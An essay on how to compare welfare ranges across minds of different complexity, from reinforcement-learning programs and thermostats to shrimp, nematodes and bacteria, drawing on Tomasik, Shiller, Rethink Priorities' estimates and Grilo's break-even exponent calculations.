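In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) propose that a learner's happiness at a given moment is its temporal difference error, the amount by which things turn out better than expected. They distinguish this from reward, which corresponds to pleasure, and leave open whether the learner experiences anything. In their example, Mary is enjoying a free drink on a plane when she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but her expectations for the future have collapsed, so overall she is unhappy.

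Applied to the corridor, this gives the program a happiness of 10 the first time it reaches the food, 9 the second and 8.1 the third, as long as it never turns back. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. A population of such agents would therefore average zero happiness, however large it was. An agent that has learned the values of the best moves but still makes some bad ones would be unhappy on average.

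Daswani and Leike compared their definition with reports of momentary happiness from an experiment in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles. The average correlation was 0.56, against 0.59 for a model that simply added up the rewards, and they call the result inconclusive.

The definition avoids the problem of added constants, as do other measures based on the same error, according to the survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017). But the definition doesn't give a welfare range. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 still multiplies happiness by 1,000 once the program has adjusted, and Daswani and Leike accept that we can't use the exact figures to determine which of two agents is happier. They suggest that one agent could judge another's experience by its own expectations, as people do when they imagine themselves in someone else's position. But a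 person who did this for a thermostat would learn how pleased a person would be in its place, not how pleased the thermostat is.

In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Brian Tomasik thinks that sentience comes in degrees, which depend on how many operations relevant to well-being a mind performs and how complex they are, rather than on the size of the reward. He imagines a robot that gets rewards for light, warmth and energy. It picks whichever reward differs most from its past average, broadcasts it to the rest of its program, and keeps a log that it can report from. This fits the outline of global workspace theory. Tomasik considers the robot marginally sentient, but nowhere near as sentient as a human, because it lacks many other abilities. He compares sentience to a symphony, which continues if any one instrument drops out. *Ethical Issues in Artificial Reinforcement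 Learning*, his companion essay on Reducing Suffering, says that present-day learners probably matter less than insects but that people may run vast numbers of them.

Weighting a program by what it can do avoids the problem of the 32-bit reward. But "very small" could mean a thousandth of a human's weight or a trillionth, and whether the programs dominate moral decisions depends on which. Tomasik also treats sentience as a loose category, like "table", that some things fit better than others. A robot could be a borderline case of sentience without its pain being faint.

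### Few feelings at full strength

Counting steps assumes that having more levels moves the best and worst feelings further apart. *The acuity problem*, an essay on comparing species, argues that a being's "acuity", the number of levels of pleasure and pain it can distinguish, can be independent of its "range", how intense those feelings can get. The essay imagines a man named Loïc, who can feel the slight unpleasantness of an overly warm room and the most excruciating agony, but nothing in between. Counting steps would give his agony a tiny fraction of the weight of anyone else's, although it is just as bad. Conversely, a complex being could distinguish trillions of levels of pain but never feel anything worse than a pinprick.

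Loïc is a convincing counterexample to the claim that a being's range is the same thing as its number of steps. The number might still be evidence of the range if the two tend to evolve together. *The acuity problem* illustrates why this is uncertain with an ant that has two levels of pain, one for mild hunger and a worse one for starvation. Its fear of drowning is only as strong as mild hunger, so it may risk drowning to reach a leaf in a puddle. Evolution could fix this by adding a level between the two for drowning, or by adding a new worst level for starvation and using the existing second level for drowning. Either way the ant would have three levels, but only the new worst level would widen its range.

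Simple animals might have a narrow range because needlessly severe pain could distract them from other needs. The essay replies that an animal close to starvation may need to ignore everything else, and that pain too weak to make it do so could be just as dangerous. Another reason to expect a narrow range is that the first sentient animals had to expand their range from nothing, so their descendants may have kept expanding it. But once some range existed, evolution could have added levels within it instead of widening it. In the discussion *Might intense agony be widespread*, one contributor expects simple animals to need fewer levels of pain but agrees that this alone doesn't imply a narrow range.

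Earlier work by Rethink Priorities suggests that animals with more complex emotions tend to have a wider range of intensity, while some kinds of cognitive sophistication seem to go with a narrower one. Rethink Priorities also found no good objective measure of intensity. This gives some reason to expect that richer minds feel more strongly, but not that a thousand levels means a thousand times the range.

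In the discussion under Buhler's essay, Riccardo Zucco compared a mind's possible states to keys and suggested that a mind with only a few keys could still strike each one with full force. If a thermostat's single step were as large as the distance between human agony and human bliss, 8 billion thermostats would match humanity.

### What else richer minds can gain and lose

Even if simple minds feel as intensely as complex ones, complex minds may have more that can go well or badly. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) identifies joy and distress with the learner's error, and hope and fear with the anticipation of an error. An agent can hope or fear only if it simulates what might happen next. The corridor program only looks up numbers in a table, so it could have something like joy or distress, but not hope or fear.

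*Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, the first post in a Rethink Priorities series, points out that on some theories of welfare, goods such as friendship and knowledge make a life better apart from any pleasure they bring. On these theories, abilities such as long-term planning and sociability, which a simple system like a thermostat lacks, could widen a being's welfare range.

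These further goods may not change the totals much. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of welfare and welfare range estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare, even if not all of it, so including other goods would probably change the estimated differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. A factor of ten would raise the number of two-state thermostats needed to match humanity from 8 × 10¹² to 8 × 10¹³. Someone who thinks love or knowledge matters far more than pleasure could reject the estimate and use a much larger factor.

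Memory and anticipation also spread a harm over time. A person may dread an operation for weeks and remember it for years. This makes the operation worse for them overall, but it doesn't necessarily make any moment worse, so it may lower their lifetime welfare without widening their welfare range. A comparison of lifetime welfare would also have to account for how long a simple system, such as a thermostat, runs.

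Michael St Jules, also in the discussion under Buhler's essay, suggested another way richness could matter. Strong feelings take up attention, and a more detailed experience may have more attention to take up, much as a screen can have more pixels. Trammell's idea that experiences differ in size left out sharpness, but this suggestion could include it. Suppose, for illustration, that a human's experience has as many separate elements as a 4K television has pixels, about 8.3 million, and a thermostat's has only one. Matching humanity would then take about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ thermostats. Ten billion thermostats per person would still outweigh humanity by about 1,200 to one. If each element of a person's experience also had 1,000 steps, a person would have 8.3 billion steps in total, still slightly fewer than the ten billion needed to match the thermostats.

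St Jules thought that ignoring the number of elements might be just as valid as giving it weight, and suspected that the choice is a matter of moral interpretation that no discovery could settle. Someone with a terrible toothache may be unable to think about anything else, and it isn't obvious that the toothache would be less bad if their eyesight were poorer. If what matters is the share of attention a feeling takes up, pain could take up all the attention of a mind with nothing else to attend to.

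## The view that simple minds could feel as intensely as complex ones

The equality view holds that all sentient beings have roughly the same welfare range, however simple they are, which corresponds to an exponent of 0. If pain can take up the whole of a small mind, the worst moment of a snail's life may be as bad for the snail as the worst moment of a person's life is for the person. The philosopher Tatjana Višak (2022) defends a similar position in a book, arguing that members of different species have the same capacity for welfare despite their cognitive differences. She opposes what she takes to be the dominant opinion, that beings with higher cognitive capacities can fare better.

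If simple systems feel as intensely as complex ones, the argument that they feel little fails, and only doubt about whether they are sentient can reduce the moral weight of a large population of them.

### Pain as command over a whole mind

In April 2026, in the discussion under Buhler's essay, Derek Shiller contrasted two ways of thinking about pain. One treats it as a physical magnitude, like weight or charge, so a smaller brain would contain less of it. Vasco Grilo said he thought of pain this way, and wondered whether its intensity might depend on the brain's electromagnetic field, whose maximum strength he assumed would grow with the number of neurons. Shiller prefers the other view, that the strength of a feeling depends on its role in the system that has it, for example on how much attention it can capture. A pain could capture all of a shrimp's attention, even though a shrimp has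 about a millionth as many neurons as a person.

Shiller is sceptical of defining consciousness by what it does, but he finds it hard to avoid defining pleasure and pain that way. Pain is bad for creatures, and creatures avoid it. If the badness of pain had nothing to do with its effects on behaviour, this match would be a strange coincidence. This is a good argument, but it explains why pain is bad better than how bad a given pain is. Creatures avoid mild pains as well as terrible ones. Within one mind, a creature usually gives up more to avoid the worse pain, but we can't compare a snail's pain with a person's in this way because no creature has to choose between them.

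Some ideas from brain research fit Shiller's view. Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering describes a lecture in which the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield says that consciousness comes in degrees. In her model, a stimulus activates a spreading group of neurons, and a larger group means more consciousness. The groups are smaller under anaesthesia and in sleep, but also during sexual arousal and some drug use, when people lose their sense of self. Those last two are among the most emotionally intense states. If Greenfield is right, the intensity of a feeling doesn't simply increase with the amount of active brain tissue, even within one person.

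Tomasik finds a similar idea in global workspace theory. If groups of neurons compete for control of the brain, the winner's power depends on how strong its competitors are, so it might make sense to measure power separately for each brain. But the measure can't just be the share of neurons that are active, because adding neurons that never fired would then make a person's pain milder. Shriver found an equally odd result for neuron counts, where redundant neurons add weight.

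Shiller also argues that, because nobody has a good theory of how to get from neurons to welfare, it is unreasonable to be confident that simpler brains have much smaller welfare ranges. Jim Buhler interprets this argument as relying on a principle of indifference, under which cases are treated alike when there is no known reason to treat them differently. Buhler has some sympathy for the principle but asks why it should apply to whole subjects rather than, say, to cells. A human has about 30 trillion cells and a nematode about a thousand, so weighting every cell equally would give the human about 30 billion times the nematode's weight instead of the same weight.

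The alternative Buhler describes is to say only that an animal's range is somewhere between zero and a little above the human range. This avoids an arbitrary choice but gives no guidance about whom to help. He adds that for people who insist on a definite starting point, counting everyone as roughly one may be better than the other options.

### Harry the human and Sam the snail

Tomasik illustrates the equality view with two characters. The first, Harry, is doing jumping jacks to music when his knee begins to hurt because 500 neurons are signaling possible injury. The music and exercise also produce 500 "I like this" signals, and Harry isn't sure whether to carry on. A minute later, only 50 of the pain neurons are firing. Harry decides that his knee doesn't really hurt and continues.

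Sam is a snail moving towards something that sexually arouses him, with 5 "I like this" signals in his nervous system. When he reaches it, an experimenter gives him a shock that produces 50 "ouch" signals, and he recoils at once. Harry's final pain also involves 50 signals, but it is only a tenth as strong as the pleasure it competes with, while Sam's is ten times as strong. Harry barely notices his pain, but the shock may be one of the most painful experiences in Sam's recent memory.

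The example makes it hard to believe that 50 pain signals are equally bad wherever they occur. It less clearly supports equality, because it compares a trivial pain of Harry's with a severe one of Sam's. Equality follows only if we also assume that a pain's intensity depends entirely on how much it dominates the creature's other concerns. On that assumption, a pain that dominates all other concerns is the worst possible for any creature, and Harry and Sam can both have one.

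Carl Shulman challenges that claim in his reply. Suppose Harry's pleasures and pains all became ten times weaker. His 500 "I like this" signals would fall to 50 and his 50 "ouch" signals to 5, so he could still make almost all the same choices. He would lose some fine distinctions, and the faintest feelings would disappear. But he would remember his earlier experiences and say that they had been stronger, richer and more important. So, according to Shulman, two minds can weigh pleasure against pain in the same way even if one feels both much more intensely.

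Tomasik accepts that Harry might remember it that way, depending on how his brain stores past emotions. But he points out that Harry would be comparing his feelings with his own earlier ones, not with Sam's. If Sam's feelings became ten times weaker, Sam would also report, if he could, that they had once been stronger.

Shulman's example still counts against the strict claim that only dominance matters, because Harry's weakened agony would dominate his mind as completely as before. A defender could answer that the weakened agony is just as bad while it lasts and that Harry's memory misleads him, but this means distrusting the only person who has had both experiences. However, the example doesn't show that Sam feels less than Harry. A person whose feelings had been ten times weaker from birth would have nothing stronger to remember, and would behave normally and call their worst pain unbearable,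 just as someone with ordinary feelings would.

### A human the size of a galaxy

Grilo objects that if physical quantities such as the number of neurons make little difference, a human the size of a galaxy would have the same welfare as an ordinary one, which he finds very counterintuitive. How much this counts against equality depends on how the giant is built. If it has 86 billion enormous neurons, it would also have the same welfare as an ordinary human on a theory that counts neurons, and would have more only on a theory that counts the amount of matter. If its neurons are of ordinary size, it has far more of them than a person does. They might all repeat the work of a normal brain, in which case it isn't obvious that the giant feels more. Or they might give it a vast range of new abilities and feelings, in which case it is harder to believe that it can't feel any better or worse than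 a person.

Tomasik considers a less extreme giant, a version of Block's brain in which a billion people each do the work of one neuron. If it performs the same functions as an ordinary brain, he is tempted to give it the same importance as one ordinary brain, in addition to the people's own importance. Counting each person as a neuron would give it less importance than an ordinary human brain, which has 86 times as many neurons as this one has people. In this case the functions seem to matter more than the size, which fits Shiller's view.

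But the people perform only the functions of a normal brain, whereas a human brain does many things that an insect's can't. Tomasik notes that other things people value seem to grow with complexity. Someone who valued the success of companies for its own sake would plausibly care more about General Electric than about a two-person start-up. Someone who valued art might prize a large, detailed painting more than a small, simple one, and it would be odd if cutting the large painting into four pieces made it four times as valuable. If simple minds count as much as complex ones, dividing a brain into separate minds would similarly multiply its value, which is the result Trammell found suspicious.

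### A circuit that fails millions of times a second

Very simple systems might suffer terribly. Tomasik reports Daniel Dewey's suggestion that as a mind gets simpler, each thing it computes takes up a larger share of its possible states. If a system can only be in pain or not in pain, pain is half of its possible states. In a mind with a million possible states, a single state of pain is a millionth of them, so by this measure the simple system's pain would be 500,000 times as intense. Dewey concluded that such a system would experience "cosmic amounts of pain".

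On the equality view, the simplest sentient minds can feel as much as humans, whereas Dewey's measure implies that they feel far more. Shiller's measure doesn't imply this, because pain can also take over a human mind completely, even though that mind could have been in countless other states.

Tomasik's own example, the branch predictor, is harder to dismiss. It is a circuit in a computer's processor. Programs constantly reach points where the next step depends on a result that isn't ready yet. The branch predictor predicts which path the program will take, so the processor can start work on that path without waiting. A simple branch predictor keeps a small counter for each such point, moves it up or down according to which path the program took, and bases its next prediction on the counter. If the prediction is wrong, the processor throws away the work and starts again from that point.

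This circuit resembles a tiny agent whose only goal is to guess correctly, so a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. If it makes 500 million guesses a second and 98 per cent are right, this worst outcome occurs ten million times a second. Tomasik thinks a wrong guess is morally trivial compared with something close to the worst outcome for a more complex agent, such as predators tearing apart a zebra while it is conscious.

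Most people would agree, but they may be judging that the circuit feels nothing. That judgement is compatible with the equality view, which applies only to sentient beings. To refute the view, someone would have to be sure that the circuit was sentient and still find its wrong guesses trivial, and it is hard to keep its sentience in mind while judging how much the guesses matter. Shiller's account also gives a reason to doubt that the view applies to the circuit. Grabbing attention means taking it away from something else, and the branch predictor, like a thermostat, has nothing else to attend to and no other aims to override.

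It is also unclear what the worst outcome for such a circuit would be. Tomasik notes that its goal could be to keep delays short rather than to guess correctly. The worst outcome would then be an endless delay, perhaps from a computer breakdown, and wrong guesses would be minor setbacks. Nothing in the circuit determines which description is correct. An animal's behaviour can provide evidence of how bad things are for it, because it gives up some goods to avoid certain harms. Tomasik cites research in which crabs made such trade-offs to avoid shocks.

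The difference between saying that the circuit doesn't suffer and saying that it suffers trivially matters more for Shiller than for Tomasik. Tomasik thinks that how much weight to give a mind is a moral choice, so for him the two are nearly the same judgement. For anyone who thinks that sentience is a matter of fact, only the claim that the circuit suffers trivially is a problem for equality.

### A minimum, then equality

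One way to keep equality without worrying about branch predictors is to require a minimum level of complexity and give everything above it the same range. Tomasik finds this less attractive than a gradual scale because it leads to absurd results near the boundary. If the minimum were 90,000 neurons, for example, a crab with 100,000 would have the full human range while a shrimp with 80,000 would have none.

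The boundary would be less arbitrary if it depended on an ability rather than a number. Tomasik describes a version in which consciousness requires some specific ability or pattern of computation, so a mind has a value of 1 if it contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. Larger brains are more likely to contain the pattern, but their size adds no further value. Someone unsure which pattern is needed would give gradually higher probabilities of sentience to more complex systems, so similar animals would get similar expected weights.

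This works only if the ability is all-or-nothing. In the discussion under Buhler's essay, Michael St. Jules argues that something can be an attentional mechanism to a greater or lesser degree, and that there is probably no objective fact about how much weight each degree deserves. If so, where to set the minimum is still partly a choice. Wherever it is set, everything just above it counts in full, so a minimum that excluded thermostats but included ants would give each ant the same welfare range as a person.

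People's intuitions about such results may not be very reliable. David DeGrazia wrote in 2008 that if insects are sentient and have equal moral status, people are routinely harming trillions of beings with full status. Few people feel any need to find out whether this is so, which he took as a sign that insects' status is lower. Tomasik replies that people have a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, since life would be much harder if insects counted. But he also sees a bias in favour of equality, because people who picture consciousness as an inner light that is either on or off will naturally assume that it is the same in everyone who has it.

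### What evolution would favour

Tomasik argues that a strong enough electric shock harms an insect's chances of reproducing more than any comparable gain could help them. The shock therefore plausibly registers as very serious in the insect's nervous system. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that simpler animals might even need stronger pain than clever ones, because they need more teaching to avoid a danger.

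But a nervous system can respond to something as an emergency without producing an intense feeling. Reflexes are fast and sometimes violent, yet they need not involve any feeling. An animal that feels pain could react strongly even to mild pain because it has a low threshold for fleeing. If intense feelings take more energy or more complicated circuits, evolution should favour simpler or more energy-efficient ways to produce the same behaviour.

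Evolution also acts on what feelings make animals do, and this depends on the feelings' relative strength. The corridor program made the same moves when its programmer multiplied every reward by 1,000. In the same way, an insect whose feelings were all a thousandth as strong as another's could make the same choices and leave just as many offspring. Unless strong feelings have some drawback for survival or reproduction, evolution gives little reason to expect simple animals' feelings to be either as strong as those of complex animals or much weaker. If there is such a drawback, evolution should have kept feelings weak in humans as well. It would give simple animals a narrower range of intensity than humans only if the drawback were greater for them or strong feelings were less useful to them.

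### Rethink Priorities' estimates

Rethink Priorities spent almost two years using evidence about particular animals to estimate their welfare ranges. It published the results as *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), edited by Bob Fischer, who led the project. The researchers assumed that only pleasure and pain matter for welfare, so their estimates concern how intense an animal's feelings can be relative to a human's. Fischer concluded that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than those humans can have.

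The method starts from prominent theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals to learn. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* explains that the researchers used these theories to identify more than 90 traits that might be evidence of how intensely an animal can feel. They then looked for evidence of each trait in each species. The evidence had many gaps, and they rarely found evidence that an animal lacked a trait.

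The book combines three models. The neurophysiological model uses measures of how much information a brain can process. The equality model gives every sentient animal the same range as humans. The simple additive model adds up the relevant traits. The book puts the probability that shrimp are sentient at 40 per cent, and the table's figures for shrimp already include that probability. The last column shows the exponent on neuron count that would produce each figure, assuming a shrimp has 80,000 neurons.

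| Model | Credence | Shrimp (human = 1) | Matching exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurophysiological | 30% | 0.00035 | 0.57 |
| Equality | 10% | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Simple additive | 60% | 0.066 | 0.20 |
| Combined | 100% | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The shrimp's weight varies more than a thousandfold between models, and half of the combined figure comes from the equality model, which has only a tenth of the credence. In the discussion under Buhler's essay, Grilo complains that the book seems to devote a single line to these credences.

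For some animals, the book's figures are higher than the median estimates Rethink Priorities published earlier, although means and medians are not directly comparable. Both sets include the probability of sentience.

| Animal | Neurons | Earlier median | Book's mean | Exponent of 0.188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 430 million | 0.515 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Chicken | 220 million | 0.332 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
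| Octopus | 500 million | 0.213 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Carp | 13 million | 0.089 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Shrimp | 80,000 | 0.031 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The last column comes from a calculation by Grilo, who fitted a power of the neuron count to the book's estimates. The best-fitting exponent, 0.188, explains 78.6 per cent of their variation. With that exponent, an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human has about 7 per cent of the human's weight, which is much closer to equality than to weighting in proportion to neuron count.

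The close fit doesn't confirm that welfare follows the neuron count, or that 0.188 is the right exponent. Grilo fitted the exponent to estimates that depend heavily on how the researchers chose and combined their models. The exponent also reflects differences in the probability of sentience, because simpler animals in the book are less likely to be sentient as well as having narrower welfare ranges. An exponent for the range alone would be even lower.

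The earlier estimates show how far the method can depart from neuron counts. Bees and silkworms have almost the same number of neurons, about 900,000 and 860,000, but the estimate was 0.071 for bees and 0.002 for silkworms, which are larvae. Any power law in the number of neurons would give the two insects nearly equal values.

### Extending the estimates to simpler organisms

In *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Grilo (2025) applied the earlier method to much simpler organisms. One of the models gave equal weight to 37 traits related to pleasure and pain and did not adjust for brain size. If an organism probably lacked a trait, the model still assigned a 12.5 per cent chance that the trait was present. One such trait was therefore enough to give any organism at least 0.3 per cent of the human range if it was sentient.

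Rethink Priorities' working figures for this model, which Grilo published, included some strange results. If they were sentient, nematodes would have 0.39 of the human range, more than the 0.30 for shrimp, and bacteria would have 0.07, more than plants. Nematodes may score high because biologists have studied them in unusual detail and so recorded more of their abilities. Grilo concluded that the method could hardly produce a very low number. He proposed taking the geometric mean of each estimate and the animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's, so that a small brain would lower the result even for an animal with impressive behaviour. For chickens and shrimp, this is equivalent to raising the neuron fraction to an exponent of about 0.6.

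Fischer replied that the method was never meant for such organisms. He and his colleagues had built it for practical questions, such as whether decision-makers can ignore insects entirely, and he said that people should be wary of using it where the probability of sentience is extremely low, though he had no precise cut-off. He thought that no conclusions about plants, nematodes or microbes follow from the estimates, and that studying those organisms would take a separate project, for which Rethink Priorities had no funding. He also disagreed that the numbers were bound to be close to 1, since some are a few orders of magnitude lower. He added that Rethink Priorities now endorses only what is in the book.

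Laura Duffy, who wrote the report on the earlier estimates, said that Fischer had thought of adult insects as the edge cases, so silkworms, which are larvae, were already beyond what he had in mind. He included them to see what the model implied, not because he thought it should apply to them.

So the estimates are no evidence that a thermostat would feel nearly as much as a person, and applying the exponent of 0.188 to thermostats would stretch it far beyond the animals it came from. But the estimates do make it harder to assume that feeling fades quickly as brains get smaller. Grilo replied to Fischer that even if every animal with fewer neurons than a shrimp counted for nothing, soil ants would still count. They have almost three times as many neurons as shrimp, and an exponent of 0.188 would give each ant about 9 per cent of a human's weight.

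## How many simple systems there are, and how steep the scaling must be

There are about six million soil ants per person, so if each had 9 per cent of a human's moral weight, together they would outweigh humanity, though a few per person would not. In October 2025, Vasco Grilo collected population estimates for 15 groups of animals, including humans, and combined them with the number of neurons in each animal. His figures can be used to work out how steep a scaling law has to be to stop real animals from outweighing humanity.

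### Fish, insects and worms

The table shows some of Grilo's groups. The last column gives the break-even exponent, with complexity measured by neuron count.

| Animal | Number alive | Neurons each | Total neurons (humanity = 1) | Break-even exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.09 × 10⁹ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1 | – |
| Chickens | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁸ | 0.009 | 0.20 |
| Farmed shrimp | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 86,000 | 0.00003 | 0.24 |
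| Wild fish | 10¹⁵ | 10⁷ | 14 | 1.29 |
| Soil ants | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 250,000 | 18 | 1.23 |
| Soil termites | 10¹⁷ | 100,000 | 14 | 1.20 |
| Soil springtails | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6,000 | 27 | 1.20 |
| Soil mites | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2,750 | 25 | 1.19 |
| Soil nematodes | 4.9 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 169 | 1.26 |

Farmed animals are easy to outweigh. Any exponent above about 0.25 gives humanity more total weight than all the world's farmed shrimp, and the same is true for chickens. Wild animals are much harder to outweigh. Soil nematodes have about 169 times as many neurons in total as humans do, so they still dominate at an exponent of 1, where welfare range is proportional to neuron count. There are 6.04 × 10¹⁰ nematodes per human, and a human has 3.58 × 10⁸ times as many neurons as a nematode. The two populations have equal total weight when the exponent is the ratio of the logarithms of these numbers, 10.78 ÷ 8.55,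 or about 1.26.

The next table shows the moral weight of each population under four exponents. The lowest, 0.19, is close to the one that best fits the estimates in Rethink Priorities' book.

| Population (humanity = 1) | Exponent 0.19 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 1.1 | 0.17 | 0.009 | 0.00002 |
| Farmed shrimp | 2.1 | 0.03 | 0.00003 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Wild fish | 22,000 | 1,300 | 14 | 0.002 |
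| Soil ants | 550,000 | 11,000 | 18 | 0.00005 |
| Soil nematodes | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 169 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

These totals leave out the probability of sentience because Grilo's exponents are meant to include it. Someone who prefers to treat that probability separately can multiply each total by their own estimate. Nematodes would then weigh less than humanity only if their probability of sentience were below one in 3.2 million at an exponent of 0.5, or below one in 169 at an exponent of 1. Grilo quotes a Rethink Priorities estimate of 6.8 per cent for nematodes, which would lower their break-even exponent from 1.26 to 1.12.

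Grilo's own threshold is slightly lower than 1.26. In his full model, soil animals have more total welfare than humans at exponents up to 1.24, and humans have more from 1.25 upwards. He compares humans with all five groups of soil animals together, which alone would raise the threshold to 1.32. But he also multiplies each animal's weight by a guess about how well its life is going. On his scale, where a fully happy life is 1, the average human life is 0.885 and the average soil animal's life is −0.25. This makes each soil animal count for about 3.5 times less relative to a human than its capacity alone would suggest, and lowers the threshold to between 1.24 and 1.25. For nematodes alone, the same adjustment gives 1.20.

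The guess about soil animals' lives is very uncertain, and Grilo says he doesn't know whether they are good or bad. The adjustment can also work in the opposite direction. He puts a farmed shrimp's life at −8.77, meaning it is almost nine times as bad as a fully happy shrimp's life would be good. At an exponent of 0.5, farmed shrimp have 3 per cent of humanity's capacity for welfare, but in his model their suffering is as large as 28 per cent of human welfare.

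Even large errors in the counts change the break-even exponent only modestly. The nematode figure starts from van den Hoogen and colleagues' (2019) estimate of 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes in roughly the top 15 centimetres of the world's soil. Grilo added about a tenth for those living deeper. If the true number were ten times lower, the exponent would fall to 1.14. Keeping the original count but using the 302 neurons of the best-studied nematode species instead of 240 would raise it to 1.28.

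Ignoring nematodes altogether doesn't help much either, because ants have a break-even exponent of 1.23. A scaling law just steep enough to keep nematodes from dominating would not keep wild fish from doing so, because their break-even exponent is the highest in the table. Fish are far less numerous than nematodes but far more complex. Most people who doubt that worms feel anything have fewer doubts about fish, so they can't rely on a low probability of sentience to discount fish.

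### Organisms without neurons

Any law based on neurons gives bacteria and plants a weight of zero. Grilo isn't certain that they lack sentience, so in January 2026 he repeated the analysis using metabolic rate, the energy an organism uses each second while at rest. His main source of data was a study by Tori Hoehler and colleagues (2023), who compiled more than 10,000 measurements from over 2,900 species, mostly animals. They found that, from bacteria to whales, resting energy use rises with the mass of carbon in the body raised to the power of 0.95. Weighting organisms by metabolism is therefore close to weighting them by mass.

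| Organism | Resting power each (watts) | Total power (humanity = 1) | Break-even exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 83 | 1 | – |
| Trees | 8 | 119 | 3.05 |
| Wild fish | 0.0004 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Soil ants | 0.00004 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Soil nematodes | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| Soil bacteria and archaea | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,370 | 1.19 |

Grilo uses an estimate of 3 × 10²⁹ bacteria and archaea (similar single-celled organisms) in soil, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ per human. Their break-even exponent is still lower than the one for nematodes measured by neurons, because a bacterium uses so little energy. If they were certainly sentient, they would outweigh humanity by 1,370 to one at an exponent of 1. A probability of sentience below one in 1,370 would reverse that. With a one-in-a-trillion probability, the break-even exponent would be only 0.46.

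Even 1,370 is probably too high. Grilo calculated a bacterium's energy use from its size, using the equation that Hoehler and colleagues fitted to their measurements. Multiplying this by the number of bacteria and archaea gives about 915 trillion watts. But according to Hoehler and colleagues, all the organisms that live in soil and feed on other organic matter use only about 50 trillion watts. Using that as an upper limit for soil bacteria and archaea lowers the break-even exponent from 1.19 to about 1.11.

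A tree uses about a tenth as much energy as a resting human, and there are more than a thousand trees per person. If trees were certainly sentient, they would together outweigh humanity even if welfare rose with the square of energy use. If welfare range rose in proportion to energy use (an exponent of 1), a cow, at 307 watts, would have 3.7 times the welfare range of a human. These results are reasons to doubt that metabolism is a good measure of how much a being can feel.

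Bob Fischer made a similar objection in reply to Grilo, pointing out that mammals and birds spend a lot of energy staying warm while other animals save energy by letting their temperature vary, a difference with no obvious connection to what they can feel. Grilo answered that producing anything takes energy, so producing welfare should too. He also argued that energy use rises roughly as a power of the number of neurons, so if welfare is a power of the neuron count, it is also a power of energy use. At best, this second argument shows that metabolism can stand in for neuron count in animals that have neurons, and it gives no reason to extend the pattern to a bacterium or an oak. The brain's energy use alone would be a more plausible measure, but Herculano-Houzel found that energy use per neuron is nearly the same across six species of rodents and primates, so for such animals this measure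 would give almost the same answer as counting neurons.

Most of the break-even exponents for wild animals and bacteria are close to 1 whichever measure we use. To see why, let T be the total complexity of a population divided by humanity's total. The number per human, R, is then T × K, where K is how many times more complex a human is than one of them. Substituting this into the formula gives:

α* = 1 + ln T ÷ ln K

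The break-even exponent therefore differs from 1 by the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals, divided by the logarithm of K. For very simple systems K is enormous, so even a large difference in total complexity changes the exponent only slightly. Nematodes together have 169 times as many neurons as humanity, which adds only 0.26 to the exponent. For trees K is only about 10, so a similar ratio adds 2.05.

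### Machines in use today

Thermostats, the standard example of a simple system, are not very numerous. Most air conditioners and refrigerators contain one, so the number of cooling devices is a rough lower limit on the number of thermostats. Our World in Data's *Air conditioning causes around 3% of greenhouse gas emissions* puts the number of air conditioners at about 2 billion, and Energy Connects' *In a Warming World, 10 Air Conditioners Are Sold Every Second* gives 3.6 billion for all cooling devices, which is less than one for every two people. Even if all of these devices were certainly sentient and could feel as much as a person, their total moral weight would be less than humanity's.

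Ovens, boilers and cars also contain thermostats. If there were ten thermostats for every cooling device, there would be about 4.4 per person. The digital thermostat from the discussion of neuron counts had 10,000 logic gates. If one gate counts as one neuron, that many thermostats would give a break-even exponent of 0.09.

Microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers that control appliances, sensors and parts of cars, are a better candidate for swamping. Design & Reuse's *The Five Biggest MCU Suppliers Accounted for 82% of 2021 Sales* (2022) reports that manufacturers shipped 31.2 billion of them in 2021, and SemiMedia (2022) reported a forecast of 35.8 billion for 2026. Some can run small learning systems. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026), for example, is about running a compact recurrent neural network on very limited microcontrollers. Such a network feeds its earlier results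 back into its later ones, which is the feature linked to consciousness in the recurrent theory.

According to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), a typical microcontroller has about 128 kilobytes of working memory, or about a million bits. A human brain has about 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. If we treat one bit as equivalent to one synapse, a human is by this measure about 570 million times as complex as a microcontroller. If manufacturers ship 31.2 billion microcontrollers a year and each lasts ten years, there are about 39 in use per person, and the break-even exponent is 0.18.

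Running programs are another possible population. Oracle's *Java* refers to more than 73 billion Java Virtual Machines, which are programs that run Java code. SQLite's *Most Widely Deployed and Used Database Engine* estimates that over a trillion SQLite databases are in active use, mostly on smartphones. A database is a poor candidate for sentience because it is a file rather than an agent, but the figure gives an idea of how many pieces of software one might count.

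Individual transistors, the tiny switches engineers use to build logic gates, are at the other extreme. *13 Sextillion & Counting* (Laws, 2018) gives an industry analyst's estimate that manufacturers had shipped 1.3 × 10²² of them by 2018. Many of those are now in landfill, but manufacturers have made many more since.

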